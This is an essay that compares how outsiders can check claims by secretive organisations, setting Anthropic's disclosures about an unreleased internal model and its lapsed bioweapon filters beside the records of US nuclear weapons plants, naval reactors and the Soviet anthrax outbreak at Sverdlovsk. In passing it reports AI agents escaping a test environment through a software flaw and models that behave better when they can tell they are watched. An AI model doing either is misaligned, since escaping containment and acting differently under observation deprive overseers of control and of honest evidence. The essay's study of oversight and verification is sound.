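Anthropic revealed that Mythos 5, then its top product, was no longer its strongest model. It had a stronger internal model called Model 2, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. With no release planned, outsiders learned of the model only because the company chose to mention it.

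How much stronger it was than Mythos 5 depends on the measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's general capability index, roughly a month of normal progress. On a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks 85 percent would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. All of these scores come from Anthropic's own tests.

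Anthropic had not put Model 2 through the full set of tests it runs before a release. It reviewed the model before letting staff use it widely, and began with a limited trial. thezvi describes this review as much shorter than the pre-release tests, consisting mostly of discussions among senior people, with evidence drawn largely from earlier versions of the model. Kwon and Casper had predicted that this sort of gap would appear when a developer has no release to prepare for.

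Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents in cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", and senior staff disagreed about whether to change the rating.

This claim names a risk and a level, which is more than SSI has offered. But the level has no strict definition. thezvi read the same arguments and leaned towards "medium", and the evidence doesn't settle which of them is right. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, while the August version covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic concluded that its models might significantly help some attackers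 but did not meet the new threshold. The narrower wording may describe the danger better, but a reader who compared only the conclusions of the two reports would miss the change.

Anthropic's most awkward disclosure concerned its classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. It introduced them for its models in May 2025, and the February report had rated the risk as very low. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to the August report's statement that the classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. This lasted eleven months, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without checks that would have stopped even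 a low-skilled attacker.

Anthropic then searched the affected conversations with another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from planned red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same company built the filters, lost track of them, chose the search tool and read the results. Anthropic sensibly concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It retroactively changed its rating for February from very low to low.

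### Why customers and journalists missed it

The filters were missing only from systems that customers never used. A customer or red-teamer who asked a public Claude model for help with a dangerous pathogen should have encountered a working filter, and would have correctly reported that the safeguard existed.

The contractors were in a better position to notice, and they outnumbered SSI's employees by about a thousand to one. Most had no reason to ask about weapons. Those who did ask, as part of a red-teaming exercise, probably took a harmful answer as a finding about the model and had no way to tell that a filter should have blocked it. Anthropic's staff could not easily see the problem either, because the setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging. Having many potential witnesses therefore helps little if none of them knows what was supposed to happen.

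The failure also gave journalists nothing to follow up. Nobody was hurt, as far as anyone knows, and no product misbehaved. When a filter silently fails to run, nobody has broken a rule that others could discover and report. A different problem on the same platforms did come out that way. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, an early version of its strongest line. Anthropic contained that problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

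Outsiders learned of the gap, then, because Anthropic chose to publish it. thezvi credited the company with revealing much that it did not have to, and thought somewhat better of it, assuming it had not left out the worst. An outsider can't test that assumption. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal documents and messages, and published the resulting criticisms. One was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that the model rated among the most informative about alignment. Readers therefore know that something important is missing, but their evidence for this is a 24-minute review that an Anthropic model carried out under Anthropic's control.

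*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, discusses an earlier version of the policy behind these reports. It calls the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". The Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review since April 2026, according to Anthropic, but did not use it for the August report. METR later reviewed that report's misalignment section.

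Voluntary disclosure also puts the candid company at a disadvantage. The Next Web observed that none of Anthropic's competitors had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. Someone who judged labs by the number of failures they published would rank Anthropic below a lab that had never looked for any.

### A proof that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He and an unreleased research version of Claude had found it together. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic has used that model, but readers can check the proof without relying on the company's word.

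Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Stating a famous conjecture in Lean takes a few lines, which experts can compare with the textbook version. A small program called the kernel then accepts each step of the proof only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. Anyone can download the file and run the kernel. They have to trust the kernel and the statement of the theorem, but not the person or program that wrote the proof.

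The first version of the proof had 17 million lines, far too many for a person to read. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified it the next day after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both the result and a later version of 76,000 lines with his own computer checks.

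Outsiders still cannot check some claims about the episode. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Mowshowitz relays Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof file does not show how they split the work. It also does not support Anthropic's statement that Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which rests on scores from the company's own tests. Outsiders can check a capability claim when the model's output contains the evidence for it, as a proof does.

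"This model is safe" has a different logical form. To show that a model can do something, one success is enough. To show that it is safe, a developer has to establish something about every situation the model might meet, including those that nobody has thought of:

- Capability: there is at least one task on which the model succeeds.
- Safety: in every situation the model will meet, the expected harm stays below the stated level.

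A single incident can refute the second statement, as the Hugging Face intrusion refuted the claim of isolation. No number of uneventful tests proves it. Anthropic's own figures give a sense of the difficulty. Its review covered 141,006 test runs and turned up three incidents. If each involved one run, the rate was about 1 in 47,000. The chance that a random sample of n runs contains no incident, when each run has probability p of one, is

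P(no incident) = (1 − p)ⁿ

At this failure rate, a sample of 1,000 runs has about a 98 percent chance of containing no failures, so an inspector who read every transcript in full would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. If n independent tests produce no failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model causes a serious incident less than once in a million runs would therefore take about three million clean tests.

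Even that assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Mills's sources doubted the second assumption, saying that the most advanced models could tell when people were watching. If a model behaves better when observed, running more tests of the same kind makes people more confident but gives them little new information.

To prove safety mathematically instead of testing for it, a developer would first need an exact statement to prove. Mathematicians agree on the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has written down "does not act against its operators" in a form that a computer could check. Sutskever's difficulty in defining "robustly aligned" suggests that the obstacle is more than notation. A proof would also apply to only one version of a model in one setting. In July the agents got out partly through a previously unknown flaw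 in another company's software, which a theorem about the model's weights would not have covered.

Narrower facts, such as whether a filter ran on every conversation last March, are more promising because records can settle them. Anthropic got that question wrong for eleven months. A certificate for it would fall far short of showing that the model was safe, but it would have exposed the largest known error in the February report.

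### Cryptographic weaknesses the public has not seen

At the end of November 2026 Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that designers expect to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly with problem size than the exponential time on which encryption usually relies.

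Anthropic had the proofs checked in Lean, but such a check can't show whether a bank's encryption is in danger. Judging that took people who knew both the mathematics and the systems in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the papers and reported in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for encryption and digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The panel also expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. Anthropic kept the model that produced the results internal throughout, which did not hinder the panel because it needed only the papers.

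OpenAI and Anthropic also found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. They reported these to the US government but have not published them. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) said that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. It also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

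That assurance is like a safety claim in that it covers a specific risk and gives a rough level for it, and all the evidence for it is secret. It does have some support from outside the labs. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) that US officials urged a faster switch to newer encryption but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The officials' wording is slightly weaker than the companies', since a threat could be immediate for a few targets without being widespread. The government is also not a neutral judge. The National Security Agency, which protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, reportedly asked both companies to pause this research, and it may have its own reasons to want a weakness kept secret.

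The case for withholding is nonetheless strong. Publishing a weakness shows capable attackers how to exploit it, and organisations take years to replace their encryption. Criminals and foreign governments may also have stored messages that they cannot read yet, and no later repair will protect those messages. Security researchers routinely tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell everyone else, and OpenAI did so with the software flaws that its agents had found. Researchers normally publish the flaw once a fix is available, so outsiders can eventually check whether the original warning was accurate, though with encryption they may have to wait a long time.

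The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If others can find the same weaknesses, a pause leaves defenders with less time without stopping attackers. This argument is strongest if competitors are close behind. If the two companies' unreleased models are as far ahead as Mills's sources say, a short pause might harm defenders less, but outsiders cannot measure that lead.

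Her position is compatible with keeping the details secret for now, and the two companies have not announced a pause. The secrecy makes it hard for anyone who runs a hospital network or a payment system to decide how much to spend on new encryption next year. They can read the panel's conclusions and reasoning about the lattice results, but for the secret results they have only a sentence from the companies and a slightly more guarded one from the government.

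## US nuclear weapons laboratories and naval reactors

Since the 1940s the US government has run two nuclear programmes under much the same classification rules, and neither has had to sell anything. One makes warheads, and the other builds and operates the reactors that power submarines and aircraft carriers. The weapons plants contaminated soil and groundwater in several states, while the navy reports no reactor accident in more than seventy years. Both programmes had secrecy and freedom from market pressure, so these cannot by themselves explain either record. Many of the old files are now open, so researchers can compare what officials told the public with what they knew.

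### Plants that regulated themselves

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over bomb-making from the army in 1947. It owned the plants, set their production targets and wrote their safety rules, while companies such as General Electric ran the plants under contract. In 1974 Congress put a separate agency, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in charge of regulating commercial power stations, but the weapons plants stayed outside its authority. In 1977 they passed to the new Energy Department, which also regulated itself.

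The Commission did care about safety. ACHRE, a presidential advisory committee that investigated Cold War radiation experiments, found that a review panel had told the Commission early on that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". By 1949 Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington State, had cut its daily emissions of radioactive iodine to a thousandth of their wartime peak. An insulated organisation can evidently improve without outside pressure. But people living near Hanford didn't know how bad the emissions had been, or when the plant made an exception to its new rules.

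Hanford released a large amount of radioactive gas in December 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and the US Air Force wanted to learn to find Soviet plutonium factories from the gases they gave off. Hanford's ordinary emissions had become too faint to practise on, since aircraft lost track of them within two miles.

Hanford normally stored spent reactor fuel for at least 90 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. During the wait most of the iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, decayed away. Its half-life is about eight days, so the share left after t days is

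share left = (1/2)^(t/8)

Fuel retains 0.04 percent of its iodine-131 after 90 days of cooling and 25 percent after 16 days. On the night of 2 December the operators dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and so held roughly 600 times as much iodine-131 as fuel cooled for 90 days. They also left off the scrubbers, which normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine from the exhaust.

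*Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, puts the recorded release at about 7,800 curies of iodine, nearly twice the forecast. A later recalculation raised the estimate to about 11,000 curies. The wind shifted, and the cloud lingered over nearby towns. Iodine in the thyroids of some animals reached 80 times the site's limit.

The Green Run, as insiders called it, probably did little harm compared with Hanford's routine work. ACHRE judged its health effects quite limited and estimated that it released roughly 1 percent as much iodine as the plant did in its worst years. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to personnel "negligible" in his secret monthly report, but he added that his safety staff would resist a repeat. His internal assessment was fairly candid but missed an important risk, because nobody yet knew that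 people, especially children, took in most of their iodine by drinking milk from cows on contaminated pasture. One of Parker's colleagues said decades later that Parker would have objected strongly had he known.

The public heard nothing about the test. Eight weeks earlier, on 7 October 1949, the Commission had agreed to publish a pamphlet on how it handled radioactive waste. The pamphlet gave no specific numbers, and its purpose was to "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria". Hanford had also tried to keep nearby farmers from finding out about the contamination. In 1946 it sent a biologist to their farms under a false name, posing as an Agriculture Department specialist, to measure iodine in the animals' thyroids while the owners looked elsewhere. The farmers had no instruments to measure the iodine themselves.

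The test came to light in 1986 through historical documents. Citizens' groups had requested them, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service. The government largely declassified the test report itself in 1989, nearly forty years after the test.

ACHRE distinguished secrecy about the existence of a hazard from secrecy about its purpose or methods. It accepted that the Air Force had good reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run, but felt unable to say whether officials could have warned people downwind without revealing that purpose. The distinction is useful for AI labs, which tend to justify all their secrecy by the need to protect their methods. A lab could announce that an internal model had escaped a test environment without explaining how it had trained the model.

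The long silence also made later reassurances less credible. ACHRE doubted that some residents would believe any federally funded study of Hanford's health effects, however well conducted. A federally funded study in 2002 found no link between thyroid disease and the iodine doses, and many residents rejected it.

### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made *pits*, the plutonium cores of warheads, from 1952 to 1989. After a serious fire in 1969, officials said there was no evidence that plutonium had left the site. Edward Martell, a chemist at a research centre in nearby Boulder, refuted this without seeing any classified documents, by finding plutonium in soil samples he took outside the fence. The Atomic Energy Commission confirmed his measurements and said that most of the plutonium had come from leaking waste drums rather than the fire.

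The public had more difficulty finding out what happened inside the sites. When people asked about specific hazards, officials often refused to answer on the ground that the records were secret, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Some of those hazards had little to do with bomb design, such as a stack of solidified waste blocks that stood in a car park for three years and crumbled in the rain and snow.

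On 6 June 1989, after a two-year investigation, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided the plant with search warrants. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that they also searched the Energy Department office that oversaw it. Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant* counts 135 boxes of records from the plant and 49 from the department.

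In 1992 the contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to ten hazardous-waste and clean-water violations and paid a fine of $18.5 million (Los Angeles Times, *Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats*). The grand jury had decided to seek charges against five Rockwell managers and three from the Energy Department, but then learned that prosecutors had been negotiating a plea for nine months (Los Angeles Times, 1993). In its report, Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) accused the department and its contractors of "an on-going criminal enterprise".

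A court order kept that report secret, but it leaked. High Country News highlighted an allegation that Rockwell had illegally burned hazardous waste for nine years, although Rockwell and the department had said in 1985 that the incinerator was out of use. If the allegation is true, they told the public something false about a specific, checkable fact. Because of the plea, no trial tested the allegation, so it deserves less weight than the ten admitted violations.

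Rockwell had no customers to lose, but it still worked for a fee. *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003), the Energy Department's own history of the site, notes that contractors' profit depended on subjective performance ratings and that the government protected them from most financial risks. A contractor in that position has to please an official who needs pits, and this pressure can be as strong as the pressure to launch a product.

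### A watchdog that depends on its host

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to review safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites. The Board has five seats and a technical staff with security clearances. It can hold investigations and send formal recommendations to the energy secretary, but it cannot fine anyone or shut anything down. The secretary must respond to each recommendation but may reject it, as the department did with one about its tritium plant at Savannah River.

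The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's influence comes from what it knows. The law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The Secretary of Energy may refuse access only to an individual who lacks a clearance or does not need it for their work.

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which in effect let it make part of that judgement itself. POGO (2018), a watchdog group, pointed out that the order also defined the "public" as people beyond a site's boundaries. This threatened to end the Board's advice on protecting workers, who face the greatest danger. Leone (2019), in *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*, reported a board member's account that staff were twice shut out of meetings at one site. Congress tightened the law in the defence act for fiscal 2020, and the department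 replaced the order in June 2020. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) later found that the original order had restricted access in ways that the statute did not.

The repair lasted about five years. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no denials to Congress for the previous six months. On 10 March 2026 two senior officials instructed field offices by memorandum to withhold draft safety rules and refer doubtful requests to headquarters. The next day the department paused its help with a review of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. A faulty tester could send current into a nuclear explosive. In July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

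The statute excludes the safety of atomic weapons themselves from the Board's functions, but its next sentence gives the Board any weapons information it needs for its work. The memorandum relies on the exclusion and leaves out the next sentence, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told the secretary in April. Congress also settled the question of drafts in the 2020 changes, which forbid the Board to publish them but not to read them. The department can still argue that officials who draft rules may speak more freely if no overseer is reading.

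By then the letterhead listed only one member, and some officials cited the lack of a quorum as a reason not to reply. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in November that the dispute continued at the Nevada site, where the department runs underground plutonium experiments.

An overseer with a legal right to see everything can thus lose access through a memo and a few vacancies on its board. The Board must still tell Congress every six months what information the department has refused to provide. Its July list names each withheld document and the reason for withholding it, so outsiders at least know which safety reviews did not happen. Evaluators who work inside AI labs under private contracts rarely have a comparable duty.

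### Rival laboratories and cleared reviewers

The Board has no authority to assess whether warheads would work or would stay safe in an accident. The United States last exploded a warhead in a test in 1992, so claims about both rest on old test data, laboratory experiments and computer models, nearly all of them secret. Los Alamos and Livermore design the warheads and have competed since Livermore opened in 1952. A third laboratory, Sandia, engineers the non-nuclear parts.

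Each year the three laboratory directors send the government a written assessment of the warheads they are responsible for and say whether any problem requires a nuclear test. By law, each director must use a "red team" that includes experts from the other laboratories to challenge the assessment. Officials must pass the reports to the president, and on to Congress, without changing them.

A rival weapons laboratory is a good critic because its staff understand the physics, already hold clearances, and may enjoy finding a competitor's mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. If they did this with unreleased models, each company would be showing its best work to the firm most able to copy it. The government owns the weapons laboratories, so it loses nothing if one laboratory's work leaks to another.

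Common ownership also weakens the check. Both laboratories depend on the same budget, the University of California helps run both, and both would suffer if Congress lost confidence in the stockpile. The full assessments are secret, so the public cannot tell how often a red team has changed a director's mind.

Scientists from outside the laboratories have sometimes reviewed secret work too. In 1949 the army set up a panel of experts to judge the safety of tests in Utah that scattered radioactive dust as a possible weapon. Its chairman, Joseph Hamilton, was enthusiastic about such weapons. He wanted the testers to replace tantalum-182, which has a half-life of 117 days, with gold-198, which has a half-life of 2.7 days, but they did not. ACHRE thought that the panel had handled the health questions responsibly, though it disapproved of the choice of chairman. The people of Utah did not know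 that the panel existed, so they could not judge its work or its chairman.

The 2006 review of ageing plutonium reached a conclusion that was made public. Plutonium damages itself as it decays, and the government wanted to know how long pits would last. According to Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group near Livermore, officials had based their case for a new pit factory largely on an estimate that pits last 45 years. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, another campaign group, asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review by people with clearances, and Congress did so. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the government on classified problems since 1960, carried out the review. Its members acted as *cleared reviewers*, outside experts who may see secret evidence and report a conclusion without revealing that evidence.

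Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, the public version of JASON's report, set out the method. For each type of warhead the laboratories estimated a margin M, the amount by which its first stage exceeds the explosive yield needed to set off the second, and the total uncertainty U in that estimate. The warhead passes as long as M is greater than U. As plutonium ages the margin may shrink, and the pit's lifetime T ends when the two are equal:

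M(T) = U(T)

In the simplest case, the margin starts at M₀ and falls by a known amount S each year, and the uncertainty stays at U₀. Then

T = (M₀ − U₀) / S

As a made-up example, a warhead that starts with a margin of 10 units and an uncertainty of 4, and loses 0.05 units of margin a year, lasts 120 years. If it starts with a margin of 5, it lasts 20 years, even though its plutonium ages at the same rate. Hemley and colleagues warned that for warheads with low margins, different ways of handling the errors give different lifetimes. The public version does not disclose which warheads have low margins.

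JASON's members heard briefings between July 2004 and June 2006, and reviewed the laboratories' analyses of old underground explosions and their experiments on plutonium spiked with a faster-decaying form to mimic decades of ageing. They concluded that most weapon types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the others had a remedy planned or under way. One weakness they identified was that laboratory staff had measured the strength of old plutonium mostly under slow, gentle loading, which may reveal little about how it behaves in an implosion.

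The review only partly meets the strict definition of verification. JASON ran no experiments, so it relied on data the laboratories had produced and selected. However, its members chose their own objections and reached a conclusion that weakened their sponsor's case for a new factory. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the branch of the Energy Department that runs the weapons complex, reported in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) that the laboratories themselves estimated a lifetime of at least 85 years for most pits. The public documents do not show why the reviewers were more optimistic than the laboratories, but either figure rules out the old estimate for most pits.

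JASON finished its next full review in March 2026 and marked the executive summary unclassified. When the Union of Concerned Scientists requested the summary, the agency blacked out all of its text, as the group complained in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). The code on the redacted pages refers to an exemption that protects officials' internal deliberations rather than military secrets. The agency released the text on 7 August, after the group had publicised the redaction. JASON had concluded in *Plutonium Aging* (2026) that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the effects seen so far cast no doubt on present performance.

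Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, noted that this finding may complicate the agency's case for making new pits on a large scale, though JASON also supported having the capacity to make them. A shorter JASON assessment in 2019 was less of a problem for the agency because it called for production to resume "expeditiously". A host that can delay or suppress a reviewer's conclusion will be most tempted to do so when the conclusion is unwelcome. An AI lab could remove this temptation by agreeing in advance that its cleared reviewers will publish their summary on a fixed date.

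### The naval record

The law that created the Safety Board leaves naval reactors outside its authority, so the naval programme, which has the better record, has had less permanent outside oversight than the weapons plants. Admiral Hyman Rickover built the programme in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. He held posts in the navy and at the Atomic Energy Commission at the same time, so he could send a request from one office and approve it in the other.

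Rickover's organisation controlled each reactor from design to disposal. It selected suppliers, trained crews, and could keep a ship in port if its reactor or crew fell short. He interviewed officer candidates himself. His representatives at laboratories and shipyards reported directly to him, and he expected regular letters about problems from the people in charge of the work. An executive order of February 1982, which Congress later wrote into law, preserves the arrangement under a director with an eight-year term. Anyone investigating a mistake therefore knows who was responsible. After the Green Run, by contrast, two officials gave different accounts of who had decided that the weather was good enough.

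The programme states that its ships have travelled more than 170 million miles on nuclear power and that its reactors have run for over 7,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). It says that in that time there has been no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Outsiders have been able to check parts of this record.

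| Outside check | What it could establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian reactor-safety experts, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed new designs | Whether a design was sound | How crews ran the reactor. The reviewers could advise but had no power to license |
| The EPA surveyed harbours used by nuclear ships | Whether radioactivity had built up in water and sediment | Very small leaks, near misses, anything at sea |
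| Foreign governments such as Japan's took measurements during port visits | The same, with instruments that the US did not control | The same |
| The General Accounting Office audited the programme's laboratories and land-based reactors in 1991 | Whether safety practices and radiation records were in order. It found no significant deficiencies | Ships in service |

The audit is strong evidence because the office that conducted it had access to classified material and had spent years criticising the Energy Department's other nuclear sites, so it was evidently willing to report bad news. But the audit took place more than three decades ago. Foreign measurements have also had problems. In 1968 Japanese monitors recorded unusual radioactivity near the submarine *Swordfish* at Sasebo, and the US and Japanese governments never agreed on the cause. In 1974 it emerged that the Japanese institute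 responsible for analysing such samples had invented some of its results.

Together, these checks make it very unlikely that the navy has hidden a large release near a port, but they are much less informative about small failures. In 2008 the navy announced that the submarine *Houston* had been leaking slightly radioactive water for about two years, including during visits to Japan. The amount was tiny, and no harbour monitor had detected it. In 2007 an internal inspection found that sailors on the *Hampton* had skipped checks on the chemistry of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. The navy's internal checks worked in this case, but outsiders learned of the episode from the navy and cannot tell how many others there were.

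The claim also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The navy's inquiry found that a burst pipe had probably led to an electrical fault and a reactor shutdown, which left the boat without enough power to surface. The navy does not count the loss as a reactor accident, because reactors are designed to shut down when something goes wrong, but Rickover's organisation later changed its procedures so that crews could restore power faster. The navy began to release the inquiry's records in 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued for them.

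By the rule used earlier for clean tests, a perfect record over 7,000 reactor-years shows with 95 percent confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3/7,000, or one in 2,300 a year. Commercial reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five of them have melted down or exploded: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If naval reactors had the same rate, the expected number of accidents in 7,000 reactor-years would be 1.75, and the chance of seeing none would be

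P(no accident) = e^(−1.75) ≈ 0.17

Counting Fukushima as one accident raises this to about 0.35. The navy's reactors may well be far safer than commercial ones, as their design and their crews' training suggest, but the absence of accidents is only modest evidence of that. An AI lab with a few years of uneventful internal use has a much shorter record.

### Which of the navy's advantages an AI lab has

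Unified responsibility is the easiest of these to copy, and many labs already have much of it. The company that designs a model usually also trains it, runs it internally and decides who may use it. But this control did not prevent Anthropic from losing track of its filters on contractor platforms. Rickover also made a named person responsible for each decision and had a steady flow of reports about small faults.

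A submarine's crew lives close to its reactor. Officers who served on such ships went on to run the programme, and the navy would lose sailors and an expensive vessel in a serious accident. These risks surely encourage care, but they can't be enough. Workers at Rocky Flats breathed the plant's air, and Soviet submariners lived as close to their reactors as American ones did, yet in 1961 a cooling failure on the Soviet submarine *K-19* killed eight of its crew within weeks. The people in danger also need enough authority to refuse an unsafe machine, and the US navy gave that authority to Rickover. AI researchers would also suffer in a global catastrophe, but most of the damage from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on people who had no part in deciding to build the model.

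Radiation is easy to measure. A badge records a worker's dose, and outsiders can use a Geiger counter in a harbour without seeing the ship's plans. But this helped people near Hanford very little while only the plant had the instruments. At an AI lab, narrow facts such as whether a filter ran are also easy to measure, but there is no equivalent instrument for detecting deception. Countries that check each other's warheads also have to let outsiders measure something without exposing a secret design.

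The navy had no customers, but it had another reason to be careful, because its ships need harbours. Japan and other allies can turn away a nuclear ship, so they were able to ask for assurances and take their own measurements. A lab that runs its strongest model on its own computers needs no such permission, though it does need chips and electricity. Nvidia could have made independent safety tests a condition of supplying Safe Superintelligence with its new hardware, but the companies' announcement mentions no such condition.

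## The Soviet biological weapons programme and its inspectors

After 1945 the United States acknowledged making nuclear weapons but kept the details secret. The Soviet Union had to hide its entire biological weapons programme, because it had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The convention took effect in 1975 and did not provide for inspectors.

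In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which passed for part of the civilian medical industry but did research, development and production for the weapons programme. Kenneth Alibek told the US Congress that as its first deputy director he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, over half of the programme (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, 1999). The state funded Biopreparat whether or not it sold any medicine, so it had no customers or investors who might have wondered what so many people were doing.

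### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet medical and veterinary journals reported in 1980 that the victims had eaten or handled meat from diseased animals. American agencies blamed an accidental release of spores from a military microbiology facility in the city.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent years asking the Soviet government to let independent scientists investigate the outbreak. In 1988 two doctors who had dealt with it came to the United States to present the official account. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and said 64 of the intestinal patients had died. Meselson and three of his later co-authors attended and thought the account plausible but in need of more evidence.

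They had reasons to find it credible. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and animals had died of it south of the city that spring. The local authorities had also acted as if meat were the cause, putting up posters warning against uninspected meat and burning meat confiscated at road checkpoints.

Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and returned in August 1993. By then Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had reportedly said that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had admitted military work was the cause. But he gave no details, and the chairman of his own committee on biological disarmament publicly doubted the claim.

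Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues wrote *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They started from a list of 68 victims who had died, which the Russian government had used to compensate families. They interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, as well as nine survivors or their relatives, and copied names and dates from gravestones. Russian pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) had already drawn attention to findings that the victims had inhaled the spores, which contradicted the official account.

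The team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. It knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77, and mapped them by where they had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April, which for most was their workplace. Fifty-seven fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Of the other nine, three lived in the strip and three more had jobs that might have taken them there, such as driving a truck.

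Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere helped to establish the date. They had attended army reserve classes at a base next to the facility and went home every evening. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first known victim fell ill on 4 April.

The team then compared the strip with wind records from the city's airport, which it obtained from an archive in Colorado. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and for most of that day. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of readings showed a wind from that direction. Six villages where livestock had died lay further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

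Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from the military facility during the day on 2 April. Infected meat would not have confined the victims to a narrow strip parallel to one day's wind, though it might have made some people ill. The result does not depend on the three people the team chose to count at home, because 57 of the 66 were in the strip even without them.

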